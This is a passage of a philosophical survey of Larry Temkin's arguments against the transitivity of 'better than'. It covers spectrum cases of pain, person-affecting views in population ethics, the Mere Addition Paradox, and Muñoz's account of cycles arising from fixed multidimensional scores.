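Members of an audience also vote in front of one another. Temkin recalls that many people at his 2012 lecture seemed dumbstruck when one person voted for the life with torture, and their reaction may have discouraged others from voting the same way. Still, if the estimates are roughly right and over 95 per cent of the same people gave each answer, then over 90 per cent gave both. The conflict would then be within the beliefs of individuals rather than between people who add and people who don't.

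Temkin also did not say how intense the pain in his question was or how long it lasted, yet he takes the answers to show that people accept the principle for every intensity and duration. Nobody in the audience had to compare E60 with E61, that is, a pain of intensity 41 for about 576 quadrillion years with a pain of intensity 40 for twice that time. People may accept a general statement but hesitate over some of its instances. Voorhoeve objects that Temkin describes the judgements as extremely strong without offering a single clearly specified series for one person, or proper evidence of how people respond to one.

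### Shorter lives and more people

Doubling the duration 99 times makes it far longer than the age of the universe, and Voorhoeve would trust our judgements only about episodes not much longer than a normal life. Temkin has tried to shorten the series to fit such a life. A man of 5 feet 2 inches is very short and a man of 6 feet 4 is very tall, but only seven two-inch steps separate them. If seven small steps also led from torture to a mosquito bite, and the duration doubled each time, we would be comparing one year of torture with 128 years of mild discomfort.

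Voorhoeve answers that Temkin does nothing to support the analogy between pain and height, and the arithmetic favors Voorhoeve. On the scale used above, seven equal steps from 100 to 1 are about 14 points each. The last step reduces the intensity from about 15 to 1 while the duration only doubles, so the total falls from 969 to 128, and the milder pain seems better. If the intensity instead fell by the same proportion each time, the totals would keep rising. But each pain would then be only about half as intense as the one before, which is not a slight difference.

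A more promising answer is to spread the pain over people instead of years. In a note to his article, Temkin says that similar arguments arise with many people who live at the same time. Suppose that in the first outcome one person is tortured for a year at intensity 100. In each later outcome, twice as many people suffer for a year at an intensity 3 points lower. Total pain, the number of people multiplied by the intensity, goes from 100 to 194 to 376 and keeps rising at every step. After 32 steps, about 4.3 billion people, roughly half of those now alive, have a year of discomfort at intensity 4. Nobody lives longer than usual. Each outcome still looks worse than the one before, since twice as many people suffer almost as much, but many people would think the last outcome better than the first.

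Someone might refuse to call steps of 3 points slight. With 99 steps of 1 point, the final outcome would require far more people than have ever lived, so smaller steps still make the numbers less realistic. But 33 outcomes allow much smaller steps than Temkin's eight.

The same structure can use benefits instead of pains. In Voorhoeve's version, the first option is to cure one young person of a terminal illness. The next is to cure a larger number of people of something slightly less bad, such as quadriplegia, and the last is to save a vast number from a headache. At each step it seems better to help the larger group, but curing the one young person seems better than preventing all the headaches.

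One difficulty with this version is that we may think we ought to cure the dying person without thinking that the outcome would be better. Voorhoeve cites Frances Kamm, who suggests that saving the multitude from a trivial harm would be disrespectful to someone with so much more at stake. If that explains the judgement, the judgement concerns how to treat people, not how to rank outcomes, so it does not threaten Transitivity. This objection does not apply to the one-person series, because there is no rival claimant to disrespect. The one-person and many-person series therefore complement each other, since the objection about extremely long lives applies only to the one-person series.

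### From a refutation to an impossibility

Temkin once took arguments of this kind to show that Transitivity fails. He now calls them impossibility arguments, because they show that the premises conflict but not which one is false.

The derivation shows that at least one of the four premises is false. Concluding that Transitivity is the false one requires a further judgement that it is less credible than each of the others, and Temkin no longer makes that judgement. Rejecting Transitivity would also have wide consequences. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, assumes it, and game theory, decision theory and much of economics depend on expected utility theory.

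Temkin compares himself to a juggler with too many valuable, fragile balls to keep in the air. He decides to let one drop, but as it nears the ground he cannot bear to lose it, so he catches it and lets another go. The same thing happens with that ball and with the next, until he is dropping the first one again.

Horta argues that there is little point in dropping Transitivity, because this does not resolve the conflict between our judgements and may make it harder to resolve. Someone who faces all hundred outcomes and accepts Transitivity must correct at least one judgement, but can then identify the best outcome. If she rejects Transitivity, she may keep every judgement and find that each outcome is worse than some other. Temkin largely agrees about this drawback but denies that it counts against the truth of the conclusion. He says that as a philosopher he seeks the truth, and that if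 some questions about value lack the kind of answer we hoped for, learning this is an advance.

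## Value that depends on which outcomes are compared

Anyone who gives up Transitivity to keep both Standard Views must compare neighbouring pains by one rule and distant pains by another. Without some reason to expect value to work this way, the two rules only restate the puzzle. Temkin's reason is that an outcome's value may depend on what we compare it with. He contrasts this with the more familiar idea that an outcome's value is the same whatever we compare it with.

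### One value for every comparison

According to the *Internal Aspects View*, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features and how they relate to one another. We judge how well the outcome does on utility, equality, justice and any other ideal that matters, and give each ideal its due weight. The result is an overall degree of goodness, which Temkin represents by a number. Let g(A) be the number for outcome A. Then A is better than B exactly when g(A) is greater than g(B), and three principles follow.

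- *Transitivity.* This holds for any ranking by fixed numbers. If g(A) is greater than g(B) and g(B) is greater than g(C), then g(A) is greater than g(C).
- *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives.* To know how two outcomes compare, it is enough to compare them directly. We work out g(A) by looking at A and g(B) by looking at B, so a third outcome cannot change either number.
- *Like Comparability for Equivalents.* If two outcomes are equally good, they compare in the same way with any third. If g(A) and g(B) are both 100, then either both are better than C, both are worse, or both are equal to it.

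None of this requires adding. Temkin allows the ideals to interact in very complex ways to determine the overall number, as long as everything that goes into it is a feature of the outcome itself. Moore's organic unities fit this description. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, illustrates them with crime and punishment. Suppose a crime has a value of −5 and the pain inflicted on the criminal also has a value of −5, but the combination creates a further good of +6. The whole is then worth −4, not −10, so it is better than the unpunished crime even though the punishment adds something bad. But it is worth −4 whatever we compare it with, so a ranking that includes it is still transitive. In an organic unity, what a part contributes depends on the rest of the same outcome, whereas on Temkin's rival to the Internal Aspects View, the value of an outcome depends on a different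 outcome, which would not come about if this one did.

Persson (2014) argues that Transitivity can fail even if nothing outside an outcome affects its value, because the relevant internal features of outcomes are imprecise. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, objects. Suppose that X and Z have different values, K and M. If the value of Y depends only on Y, it cannot be both K and M. So if Y seems exactly as good as X when we compare those two, and exactly as good as Z when we compare those two, either one of the judgements is an illusion or the value of Y changes with the comparison. The objection is sound if goodness is a single quantity. It does not apply to Muñoz's proposal, on which each outcome has fixed scores on several dimensions and no overall total.

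### A different value for each comparison

The explorer Wilfred Thesiger crossed the Empty Quarter of Arabia by camel. He later wrote that to do so when he could have gone by car "would have turned the venture into a stunt". Dancy thinks this attitude is rational. The journey would have been just as hard and dangerous, but whether it was a venture or a stunt depends on whether there was a much easier way to do it.

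Temkin defines the *Essentially Comparative View* as the view that which factors are relevant to how good an outcome is, and how much they matter, may vary with the alternative or alternatives. An outcome's value can therefore depend on what it is compared with. Let g(A | B) be the value of outcome A when compared with outcome B. A is better than B if g(A | B) is greater than g(B | A).

We can now see where the argument for Transitivity stops. If A is better than B and B is better than C, we know that

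g(A | B) > g(B | A) and g(B | C) > g(C | B).

On the Internal Aspects View, the value of B appears in both inequalities and links them. Here, g(B | A) and g(B | C) may differ, so B's value need not link them. Comparing A with C also requires g(A | C) and g(C | A), which appear in neither inequality. The first inequality could be 10 > 8 and the second 6 > 5, while A is worth 3 and C is worth 7 when compared with each other.

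The principle of Like Comparability for Equivalents fails for the same reason. If A and B are equally good, then g(A | B) equals g(B | A), but this implies nothing about how either compares with C. Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives holds if the values of A and B, when compared with each other, depend only on those two outcomes, because their ranking then stays the same when C becomes available. It can fail if the values depend on every available outcome, because adding C can then reverse the ranking.

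Transitivity may still hold if values shift in this way. But Handfield argues, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, that those who deny that outcomes have fixed degrees of goodness must accept either that Transitivity fails or that some outcomes are incomparable. If their ranking were transitive and ranked every pair of outcomes, we could number the outcomes from worst to best, and these numbers would serve as fixed degrees of goodness. Handfield calls the argument suggestive rather than decisive. He would accept incomparability, which many philosophers already believe in, before he gave up Transitivity.

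### Duration in near and distant comparisons

The pain series shows how the relevance of a factor might change. E98 is a pain of intensity 3 for 2⁹⁷ years, and E99 is a pain of intensity 2 for twice as long. In comparing these two, it seems right to multiply intensity by duration, so we have

g(E98 | E99) = −3 × 2⁹⁷ and g(E99 | E98) = −4 × 2⁹⁷.

E98 is therefore better. But when most people compare E99 with E1, the year of torture, they follow the Second Standard View instead of multiplying. If only intensity matters in this comparison, E99 is worth −2 and E1 is worth −100. E99 is then worth about −6 × 10²⁹ when compared with E98 and −2 when compared with E1, although E99 itself has not changed.

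Temkin calls principles *limited in scope* if, like the two Standard Views, they apply to some pairs of outcomes but not others. He points out that many familiar principles are limited in this way. For example, the Pareto Principle ranks one outcome above another if somebody fares better in it and nobody fares worse, and people usually apply it only to outcomes that contain the same people. According to Temkin, a principle is essentially comparative whenever it applies to O1 and O2 but not to O1 and O3.

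*In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (Horta 2014) replies that the series involves no essentially comparative principle. The First Standard View alone gives no reason to think that E100 is better than E1, and the Second alone gives no reason to rank neighbouring outcomes. The cycle appears only when we combine them, and Horta thinks it shows that our intuitions conflict. Temkin agrees that no single principle explains the cycle, but maintains that the factors relevant to assessing E1 depend on whether we compare it with E2 or with E100, which is all the Essentially Comparative View requires.

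That answer describes the judgements correctly, but an opponent will ask why duration should stop mattering. With a threshold of 50 points, duration counts when we compare E1 with E51 but not when we compare E1 with E52, and it is hard to see what could justify the difference. The notation g(A | B) can record any pattern of pairwise judgements, including a mistaken one. To support the Essentially Comparative View, we need a case with an independent reason for the value to shift.

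### The Narrow Person-Affecting View

Population ethics offers such a reason. In 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Temkin develops this idea into the *Narrow Person-Affecting View*. It distinguishes independently existing people, who exist whatever we choose, from dependently existing people, whose existence depends on our choice. On this view, when we assess outcomes, we should want independently existing people to be as well off as possible and ignore dependently existing people, except that we should avoid harming them. We harm a dependently existing person only if she exists and is better off in another available outcome. The size of the harm depends on how much better off she would be in the available outcome that is best for her.

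We harm someone by creating her at level 800 if she could have existed at level 1,100, but not if 800 was the highest level possible for her. If we do not create her, we harm nobody.

Temkin applies the view to a planet inhabited by ten billion people, group A. They can stay as they are or help to settle another planet with ten billion new people. The possible outcomes, in his numbering, include these:

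| Outcome | Group A | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1,000 | (nobody) | (nobody) |
| IV | 1,100 | 800 | (nobody) |
| V | 800 | 1,100 | (nobody) |
| VI | 800 | (nobody) | 1,100 |

In IV, the new planet is slightly less hospitable than the old one, but trade makes group A better off. In V, group A makes sacrifices so that group C can live on a more hospitable planet. In VI, group A makes the same sacrifices, but an entirely different group lives there.

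Outcomes IV, V and VI each have ten billion people at 1,100 and ten billion at 800. Each has a total of 19 trillion, compared with 10 trillion for I, and an average of 950, compared with 1,000 for I. All three therefore rank above I by total and below it by average. If we look only at how many people are at each level, we cannot rank any of the three above another.

On the Narrow Person-Affecting View, we can. For each pair of outcomes, the table shows how much each member of a group loses in one compared with the other, counting only groups that exist in both. The groups are the same size, so we can compare the losses directly.

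| Pair | Loss in the first outcome | Loss in the second outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV and I | none | A loses 100 | IV is better |
| I and V | none | A loses 200 | I is better |
| IV and V | C loses 300 | A loses 300 | equally good |
| V and VI | none | none | equally good |
| IV and VI | none | A loses 300 | IV is better |

IV is better than I, and I is better than V. By Transitivity, IV should be better than V, but they are equally good. V is also as good as VI, so IV should be as good as VI, but it is better. This violates Like Comparability for Equivalents, because IV and V are equally good but compare differently with VI.

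If we count each loss as a negative value, V is worth −200 when compared with I, −300 when compared with IV, and 0 when compared with VI. These values differ because a loss is the difference between how someone fares and how the same person would otherwise have fared, so it cannot be found by looking at one outcome alone. Temkin thinks many people would agree with all these verdicts, at least partly on person-affecting grounds.

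The same view can also produce a cycle. Bosco (2020) discusses such a case, which goes back to Parfit, in *Defending the transitivity of “better than” in the face of axiological relativity*. Suppose Tom is at 100 and Dick at 50 in outcome X, Dick is at 100 and Harry at 50 in Y, and Harry is at 100 and Tom at 50 in Z. Only Tom exists in both X and Z, and he is better off in X, so X is better than Z. Likewise, Z is better than Y because Harry is better off in Z, and Y is better than X because Dick is better off in Y. Each outcome is therefore better than one of the others and worse than the other.

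The cycle disappears if we compare all three outcomes at once, because each then contains exactly one person who is 50 points below his best available level. Bosco notes that Temkin himself points this out. But in pairwise comparisons, we still cannot infer how X compares with Y from how each compares with Z.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit's puzzle about two continents has the same structure. Suppose that the original ten billion people are at level 100 in both A and A+, that A+ adds ten billion people at level 50, and that all twenty billion are at level 80 in B. The usual judgements are that A+ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A+, and that B is worse than A. These judgements are inconsistent if "at least as good as" is transitive.

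On the Narrow Person-Affecting View, we can accept them all. When we compare A with A+, nobody loses anything in either, so the two are equally good. When we compare A+ with B, everybody exists in both. The original people lose 20 each in B and the others lose 30 each in A+, so B is better. When we compare A with B, only the original people exist in both, and they lose 20 each in B, so A is better. The value of A+ changes with the alternative. The extra people's low position counts against A+ when the alternative is B, where they would be better off, but not when it is A, where they would not exist.

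The ranking becomes a cycle if adding the new people also raises the original ones from 100 to 101. A+ is then better than A, A is still better than B, and B is still better than A+, because the original people's loss in B is now 21, less than the others' loss of 30 in A+.

Handfield also notices that the ranking of A and A+ may reverse when B is available. On Bosco's reading of the Narrow Person-Affecting View, the better outcome is the one with less harm, and we measure each person's harm against the best that any available outcome offers that person. With all three outcomes available, the original people lose 1 each in A, the others lose 30 each in A+, and the original people lose 21 each in B. A is now best, although A+ is better than A when B is unavailable. "Better than" remains asymmetric within any given set of alternatives, but not from one set to another. Handfield concludes that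 we must be careful not to combine verdicts from different sets, and he argues that betterness can still be transitive within each set.

Parfit wrote that the inequality of A+ is a bad feature but denied that it makes A+ worse than A, because it arises through the mere addition of people with good lives. Temkin took this to suggest that equality is essentially comparative. On his account, the inequality is not objectionable if the extra people would otherwise not exist, but it may be objectionable if they would otherwise be better off.

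Dancy objects that this confuses two explanations of why the inequality does no harm, one based on where A+ came from and the other on what we compare it with. The mistake is easy to make here because A is both the origin of A+ and its alternative. If inequality is harmless because it arises through addition, the value of A+ depends on its history, which is the same whatever the alternative. We can then keep Transitivity, but we cannot accept all of the judgements in the puzzle. Moore's account of wholes does not let us accept them all either, since it too gives A+ a fixed value. Only a value that varies with the alternative lets us keep the judgements, and to that extent Dancy agrees with Temkin. But he denies that Temkin has given us good reason to believe that value varies in this way.

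### Histories and identities

Dancy mainly objects that Temkin treats the Internal Aspects View as if it assessed snapshots, which record how many people are at each level but not who they are or how they got there. Temkin considers a world in which three of four groups die of old age and the remaining group's lives get worse. The worst-off people who are left are better off than the worst-off people before, but it would be absurd to call this an improvement, even for someone who cares especially about the worst off. Dancy agrees, but he says that this judgement depends on how the later situation came about, and that deaths and declines are part of an outcome's own history, so someone who believes in fixed value can take them into account.

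Another of Temkin's examples helps clarify the distinction. In a world W1, new people come into existence each day, spend their first day in Hell, and then go to Heaven forever. The population triples daily, so on any day two-thirds of the people who exist are in Hell. W2 contains the same people, but each spends their first day in Heaven and then eternity in Hell. On any day, W2 looks better, since two-thirds of its people are in Heaven. But W1 is far better for every person, and Temkin concludes that we have to consider how people fare as well as how much well-being there is. This seems right, but a whole life is a feature of one outcome, so we can see that lives in W1 are good without knowing that the same people would exist in W2.

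To show that value is comparative, we need a case in which it matters who would exist in *another* outcome, and Temkin gives one. O1 contains infinitely many people, each on a different planet at a different time. The first is at level −1, the second at −2, the third at −3, and so on, where any life below zero is worse than not existing. In O2, the levels are −11, −12, −13 and so on. If different people exist in the two outcomes, O1 seems at least as good as O2. Now suppose that everyone in O2 also exists in O1, ten levels lower, so that the person at −11 in O2 is at −21 in O1. The first twenty people in O1 exist only there. O1 is now worse for everybody in O2 and contains twenty additional people who would be better off never existing, so O2 seems clearly better. The two versions of the case have the same levels in each outcome and differ only in the identities of the people.

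This example's weakness is that it requires infinite populations. If O2 had only a thousand people, and each of them existed in O1 ten levels lower, O1 would have 1,020 people and a much worse total, so an ordinary sum would favour O2 without tracking anyone's identity across the outcomes. Temkin allows that infinity itself gives us reasons to call O1 and O2 equally good. The planets and the Mere Addition Paradox are better evidence because they involve only finite numbers.

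Dancy also has an answer to these finite cases. He finds it peculiar and unnecessary to read a person-affecting view as saying that we can compare outcomes only with respect to the people they share. On his reading, what matters is whether people's lives get better or worse in the course of events. He says Narveson cared about increases and decreases in people's happiness, which occur within each outcome.

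We can apply this reading to Temkin's planets. Group A starts at 1,000, so its members gain 100 in IV, lose 200 in V and VI, and stay the same in I. Groups C and D come into existence at their levels and neither gain nor lose. The scores are 100 for IV, 0 for I, and −200 for V and VI. This ranking is transitive and agrees with the Narrow Person-Affecting View about four of the five pairs in the table. The exception is IV and V, where IV now comes out better. To accept this, we have to say it does not matter that group C is 300 points worse off in IV than in V. Temkin believes that if we are going to bring these people into existence, their interests should count as much as everyone else's. That belief, more than neutrality about creating people, forces him to compare outcomes person by person.

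### Replacing the Narrow Person-Affecting View

Temkin accepts that the Narrow Person-Affecting View is implausible in cases like Parfit's Non-Identity Problem, where our choice determines which people will exist. Suppose that group A will be at 1,000 either way, and that we can create either group C at 800 or group D at 1,100. Nobody would lose by either choice, since members of C could not be better off and members of D would otherwise not exist. The Narrow Person-Affecting View therefore implies that the two outcomes are equally good, but most people think creating D would be better. Temkin says the view is also implausible as stated in many other cases, but he still thinks it is relevant in a large range of cases, including the ones about the planets.

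If the view is relevant only to some comparisons, it is limited in scope, and Temkin argues that this alone can make Transitivity fail. Dancy makes a chart to test this. Five principles apply to every pair of outcomes and give A, B and C totals of 9, 6 and 2. A sixth applies only when A is compared with C, and gives them −2 and 10. A then beats B by 9 to 6 and B beats C by 6 to 2, but C beats A by 12 to 7.

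Dancy asks why B should not score 0 on the sixth principle. The totals would then be 7 for A, 6 for B and 12 for C, and the ranking would be transitive. He compares this with a standard that judges people by their sexual behaviour only if they are married. An unmarried person neither gains nor loses by this standard, so we can give her 0. A married person's infidelity still counts against him when we compare him with her.

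A score of 0 seems right for marriage but not obviously right for existence. If a person who does not exist scores 0 and a good life scores above 0, then creating a happy person makes an outcome better, which Narveson denied. Those who agree with him will want to leave a gap in the chart instead of a 0, but fixed scores with gaps can also produce cycles.

Other philosophers revise the person-affecting view itself. Bosco reports that Melinda Roberts and Jacob Ross both read Temkin's version as a way of minimising harm, where failing to create somebody is never a harm. Ross proposes a different person-affecting principle, which is meant to fit our intuitions about the Mere Addition Paradox and keep Transitivity. Bosco prefers a weaker principle, taken from Ralf Bader, that allows us to match people in one outcome with different people in another. In the case of Tom, Dick and Harry, we can match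 Tom in X with Harry in Z, both at 100, and Dick in X with Tom in Z, both at 50. X and Z are then equally good, as are the other pairs, so there is no cycle. Bosco argues that from an impartial point of view it does not matter which person has the better life, and that nobody would think of ranking X above Z if the names were removed.

This is a strong objection to the cycle, because the cycle depends entirely on the names. It is harder to accept in the case of the planets. Temkin describes a *Wide Person-Affecting View* that also lets us match different people. We can match the members of group A in outcome I, who are at 1,000, with the members of group C in outcome V, who are at 1,100. Everyone in outcome I then has a better-off counterpart in V, and V contains ten billion more lives well worth living, so on this view V is better. But the ten billion people who already exist are 200 points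 worse off in V, and their counterparts are strangers who need never have existed. Anyone who thinks outcome I is better than V for this reason has to care who the people are.

Horta keeps some concern for particular people but changes which ones have priority. On one of his principles, we should give priority to people who exist in the actual world. On another, priority goes to those who exist in whichever outcome occurs first. Such principles can rank A above a certain version of A+ when A is actual, and A+ above A when A+ is actual. Horta argues that this does not threaten fixed value. If being actual is one of an outcome's own features, then A when actual and A when merely possible are two outcomes, each with its own value. If it is not, then the principles compare outcomes together with their circumstances, not outcomes alone.

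Temkin agrees that such principles may guide our choices without showing which outcome is better in itself. Suppose the A people are at level 100 and the B people at 50 in outcome Q, and these levels are reversed in R. If only the A people exist now, at 75, moving to Q would be desirable and moving to R undesirable. If only the B people existed now, at 75, the reverse would be true. We cannot infer that Q is better than R, since the same reasoning would prove that R is better than Q. Temkin adds that we should expect this if the principles are essentially comparative. Horta's relabelling saves Transitivity, but only by treating outcome A when actual and outcome A when merely possible as different items in the ranking, so what we learn about one does not directly apply to the other.

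### Whether Transitivity is true by definition

If "better than" is transitive because of what the words mean, as Broome maintains, no example could show otherwise. The philosopher Michael Huemer supports this claim with two premises. The first is that to be better than something is to have a higher degree of goodness than it, and the second is that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing, not a relation between it and something else. Degrees of goodness are then ordered like numbers, so Transitivity follows. "Heavier than" is transitive for the same reason, because each object has its own weight.

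The second premise is the Internal Aspects View. Someone who accepts the Essentially Comparative View can agree that the better outcome has the higher degree of goodness, but hold that this degree depends on which outcomes are compared. Temkin therefore thinks that if Transitivity is true, it is true because of the structure of value. His answer to Broome also applies to Huemer, since no definition of "better" can settle which outcomes we have most reason to rank higher.

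Bosco raises a more serious difficulty for Temkin. Even when we use different factors to compare different pairs, we may be tracking a single property. Suppose we cannot measure volume directly. We compare two square prisms of the same height by the lengths of their bases, two lumps of the same material by weight, and two waterproof objects by how much water they displace. The relevant factor changes from pair to pair, but "has a greater volume than" is still transitive. If our methods produced a cycle, we would conclude that one of them was wrong. Bosco's example of a bad method is to assume that, of two prisms of equal height, the one with the longer base edge is always larger. This fails when we compare a square base with 1.25-metre edges, which has an area of about 1.6 square metres, to a regular hexagonal base with 1-metre edges, which has an area of about 2.6.

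So the fact that different considerations are relevant to different comparisons does not show that Transitivity fails. The Standard Views and the Narrow Person-Affecting View might be rules of thumb that work for some pairs of outcomes and mislead us about others. But goodness differs from volume. We know what volume is independently of our methods for comparing it, so we could in principle measure it to find out which method was faulty. For goodness, we have only our reasons for ranking one outcome above another. If these reasons are all good and the rankings they support still form a cycle, we have no independent measure to show which reasons to discard.

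Some philosophers avoid the conflict by saying that the Essentially Comparative View makes Transitivity inapplicable rather than false. On this proposal, either "better than" stands for a different relation in each comparison, or the items compared are "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Temkin thinks that this move, even if defensible, leaves practical and theoretical difficulties much like those of rejecting Transitivity. As Dancy explains, we could put all these relativised items in one ordering, but it would only record comparisons we had already made. If a new alternative appeared, we could not infer from the places of A and B in the ordering how either compared with it.

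## Cycles from fixed scores on several dimensions

Temkin thinks Transitivity follows if an outcome's value depends only on its own features, because he pictures such values as points on a line. He writes that a linear scale could "(perhaps)" represent them, and in a note to *Rethinking the Good* he allows that some other version of the Internal Aspects View might permit cycles. Muñoz argues that the linear scale is a separate assumption, and that without it outcomes with fixed values can form a cycle.

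### What guarantees Transitivity

Let g(A | B) again be the value of A when compared with B. Muñoz identifies three conditions:

- *Scores.* A is better than B exactly when g(A | B) is higher than g(B | A).
- *Internal scoring.* g(A | B) = g(A | C) whatever B and C are, so we can simply write g(A).
- *One-dimensional scoring.* We can assign a real number to each value so that one value is higher than another exactly when its number is greater.

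Scores, Internal scoring and One-dimensional scoring together entail Transitivity. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. By Scores and Internal scoring, g(A) is higher than g(B), and g(B) is higher than g(C). By One-dimensional scoring, the number for g(A) is greater than the number for g(B), which is greater than the number for g(C). "Greater than" is transitive among numbers, so the number for g(A) is greater than the one for g(C). One-dimensional scoring works in both directions, so g(A) is higher than g(C), and by Scores, A is better than C.

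This proof needs One-dimensional scoring as well as fixed values. If values are not numbers, "higher than" is just some relation between them, and we can't assume it is transitive. Muñoz points out that Temkin's main definition of the Internal Aspects View does not mention One-dimensional scoring, and so uses the name for any view that accepts Scores and Internal scoring.

Although the value is called "internal," the proof requires only that it stay the same across comparisons. A baseball team's number of wins in a season depends on the other teams in the league, so it is hardly an internal feature of the team. But the number is the same whichever team we compare it with, so ranking teams by wins is transitive.

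### Winning on most dimensions

In Muñoz's example of a cycle without One-dimensional scoring, Alan, Betty and Chico must all have the same snack. Each number measures how good a snack is for one of them.

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 3 |

The value of each outcome is a list of three numbers, one for each person: (10, 0, 1) for apples, (5, 2, 0) for bananas and (0, 1, 2) for cherries. If we compare lists by their sums, apples are better than bananas and bananas are better than cherries. Adding turns each list into a single number, so this method satisfies One-dimensional scoring and the ranking is transitive.

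Suppose instead that one list ranks above another if it is higher on most dimensions. Apples rank above bananas because they are better for Alan and Chico. Bananas rank above cherries because they are better for Alan and Betty. Cherries rank above apples because they are better for Betty and Chico. This is a cycle, even though every list stays the same and every dimension counts equally in every comparison. Social choice theorists call it Condorcet's Paradox, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied majority voting. Here the dimensions, which are ways an outcome can be good, take the place of voters.

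One may doubt that a list of three numbers can be a value, since the question "How good is it?" seems to call for one answer. Muñoz replies that a list is one answer with several parts, like a restaurant review that gives four stars for price and five for taste. An objector could ask how good the restaurant is overall, but that question assumes that the stars combine into a single grade, and whether values combine this way is the point in dispute.

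Majority rule ignores how much each snack matters to anyone, so apples would still lose to cherries if we multiplied Alan's numbers by a million. But it has one advantage over adding, which is that it requires only each person's ranking of the snacks, not a common scale. The sums in the table assume that one unit of benefit to Alan is the same amount as one unit to Betty, and the economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that such comparisons between people make sense.

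Muñoz credits the same point to Leo Katz, who made it in a 2015 article on Temkin's book. Katz observed that when majority rule produces a cycle, the criteria stay the same in every comparison, and the cycle "inheres in the very method of aggregation".

Temkin himself had published a similar case, using three dice, in a footnote to his 1987 article. Die A has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, die B has 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, and die C has 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3. Of the 36 equally likely results when A is rolled against B, A wins 18 and loses 15. B wins 14 against C and loses 13, and C wins 18 against A and loses 15. The rest are ties. Each die is likelier to beat the next than to lose to it, even though its faces are the same whichever die it is rolled against.

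### When a large gap on one dimension decides

Majority rule needs at least three dimensions to produce a cycle, but some other rules need only two. Handfield invented the relation "more ertnog than" to show this. The taller of two objects is more ertnog if their heights differ by two inches or more; otherwise, the heavier one is.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (inches) | 11 | 12 | 13 |
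| Mass (pounds) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A and B differ in height by one inch, so mass determines the comparison, and A is more ertnog than B. B is more ertnog than C for the same reason. But C is two inches taller than A, so C is more ertnog than A. The cycle depends only on the objects' heights and masses.

Being ertnog is of no value to anyone, but Muñoz finds the same structure in a choice Temkin describes from his own life. Temkin could leave his house without a fireplace, pay $800 for one that would make it moderately comfortable, or pay $1,100 for one that would make it very comfortable. The better fireplace seems worth the extra $300, and the cheaper one seems worth $800, but $1,100 seems too much to spend on any fireplace. This cycle arises if the cheaper option is better whenever the costs differ by, say, $1,000 or more, and the more comfortable option is better otherwise.

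Adding the values rules out the cycle. If the cheaper fireplace is worth more than $800 to Temkin, and the better one is worth over $300 more than that, then the better one is worth more than $1,100. A fixed budget would not produce a cycle either. If Temkin refused to spend over $1,000 on anything, the better fireplace would be worse than both the cheaper one and nothing, and the cheaper one would be best. The cycle appears only if the size of the gap between two options decides which consideration counts. Muñoz takes this distinction from Justin Klocksiem, who separates views on which goods above some fixed level outrank those below it from views on which a sufficient difference matters. Only the first kind preserves Transitivity.

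Psychologists call such a rule a lexicographic semiorder. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Violations of transitive preference*, treat it as one of two explanations of why people's choices sometimes form a cycle.

### The population series

Muñoz applies the same rule to the series that leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. He imagines 100 populations that share no members. Everyone within a population has the same quality of life. Each population is ten times as large as the one before it, and its quality of life is one point lower.

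| Population | Number of people | Quality of life | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10¹¹ | 100 | 10¹³ |
| P2 | 10¹² | 99 | 9.9 × 10¹³ |
| P3 | 10¹³ | 98 | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| P99 | 10¹⁰⁹ | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ |
| P100 | 10¹¹⁰ | 1 | 10¹¹⁰ |

The score of each population is a pair of numbers, its average quality of life and its total well-being. If two averages differ by less than 99 points, the population with the higher total is better. If they differ by 99 points or more, the population with the higher average is better. (One of the rules in Muñoz's article reads "more than 99", which would leave the two ends of the series unranked, and one line of the article gives the cycle in reverse. His explanation of the example requires the version given here.)

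The total rises at every step, so P100 is better than P99, P99 is better than P98, and so on down to P1. But P1 and P100 differ by exactly 99 points, so P1 is better than P100. The scores are the same in every comparison, but the total affects the result in only some of them. Muñoz says that quality "screens off" quantity in the comparison between P1 and P100.

Three populations from the series are enough to form a cycle. P100 is better than P50, P50 is better than P1, and P1 is better than P100. Muñoz concludes that the cycle does not depend on a long chain of small differences, or on vagueness, since the cut-off is sharp.

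The sharp cut-off also makes his rule hard to believe. P2 and P100 differ by 98 points, so his rule ranks them by total, which makes 10¹¹⁰ lives barely worth living better than a trillion lives at 99. Somebody who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion will reject this too. Lowering the cut-off to 50 points would help with this pair but still leave a sudden change, as with duration in the pain series. Fixed scores don't remove this difficulty, because the unexplained change is now in the rule that combines the scores.

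Muñoz calls his rules simplistic and asks whether there is a plausible one far enough from adding to allow cycles. A rule need not contain a jump. The other explanation that Ranyard and colleagues examine, the additive difference model, weighs the difference on each dimension and then adds the weighted differences. Suppose that we compare two populations in the series that are k places apart. The later one is larger by k powers of ten, but its quality of life is k points lower. Let the gain in size count for k and the loss of quality count for k²/50, so that large losses of quality matter more than proportionately. The net advantage of the later population is

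k − k²/50.

Between neighbours, k is 1 and the advantage is 0.98, so each population is better than the one before it. The advantage is zero between populations 50 places apart, and between P1 and P100 it is 99 − 196.02, or about −97, so P1 is much better than P100. The cycle remains, but the importance of quality now grows smoothly with the gap. We would still need a reason to count one loss of ten points for more than ten losses of one point. Someone may feel they have such a reason if they think that a large loss transforms a life and a small one barely affects it, but not if they think the large loss just consists of the small ones.

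### Gaps for people who do not exist

Cycles that depend on who exists seem the hardest to explain with fixed scores, because someone's well-being matters in one comparison and not in another. To solve this, Muñoz leaves a gap in an outcome's score for anyone who doesn't exist in it.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | (gap) |
| Betty | (gap) | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | (gap) | 20 |

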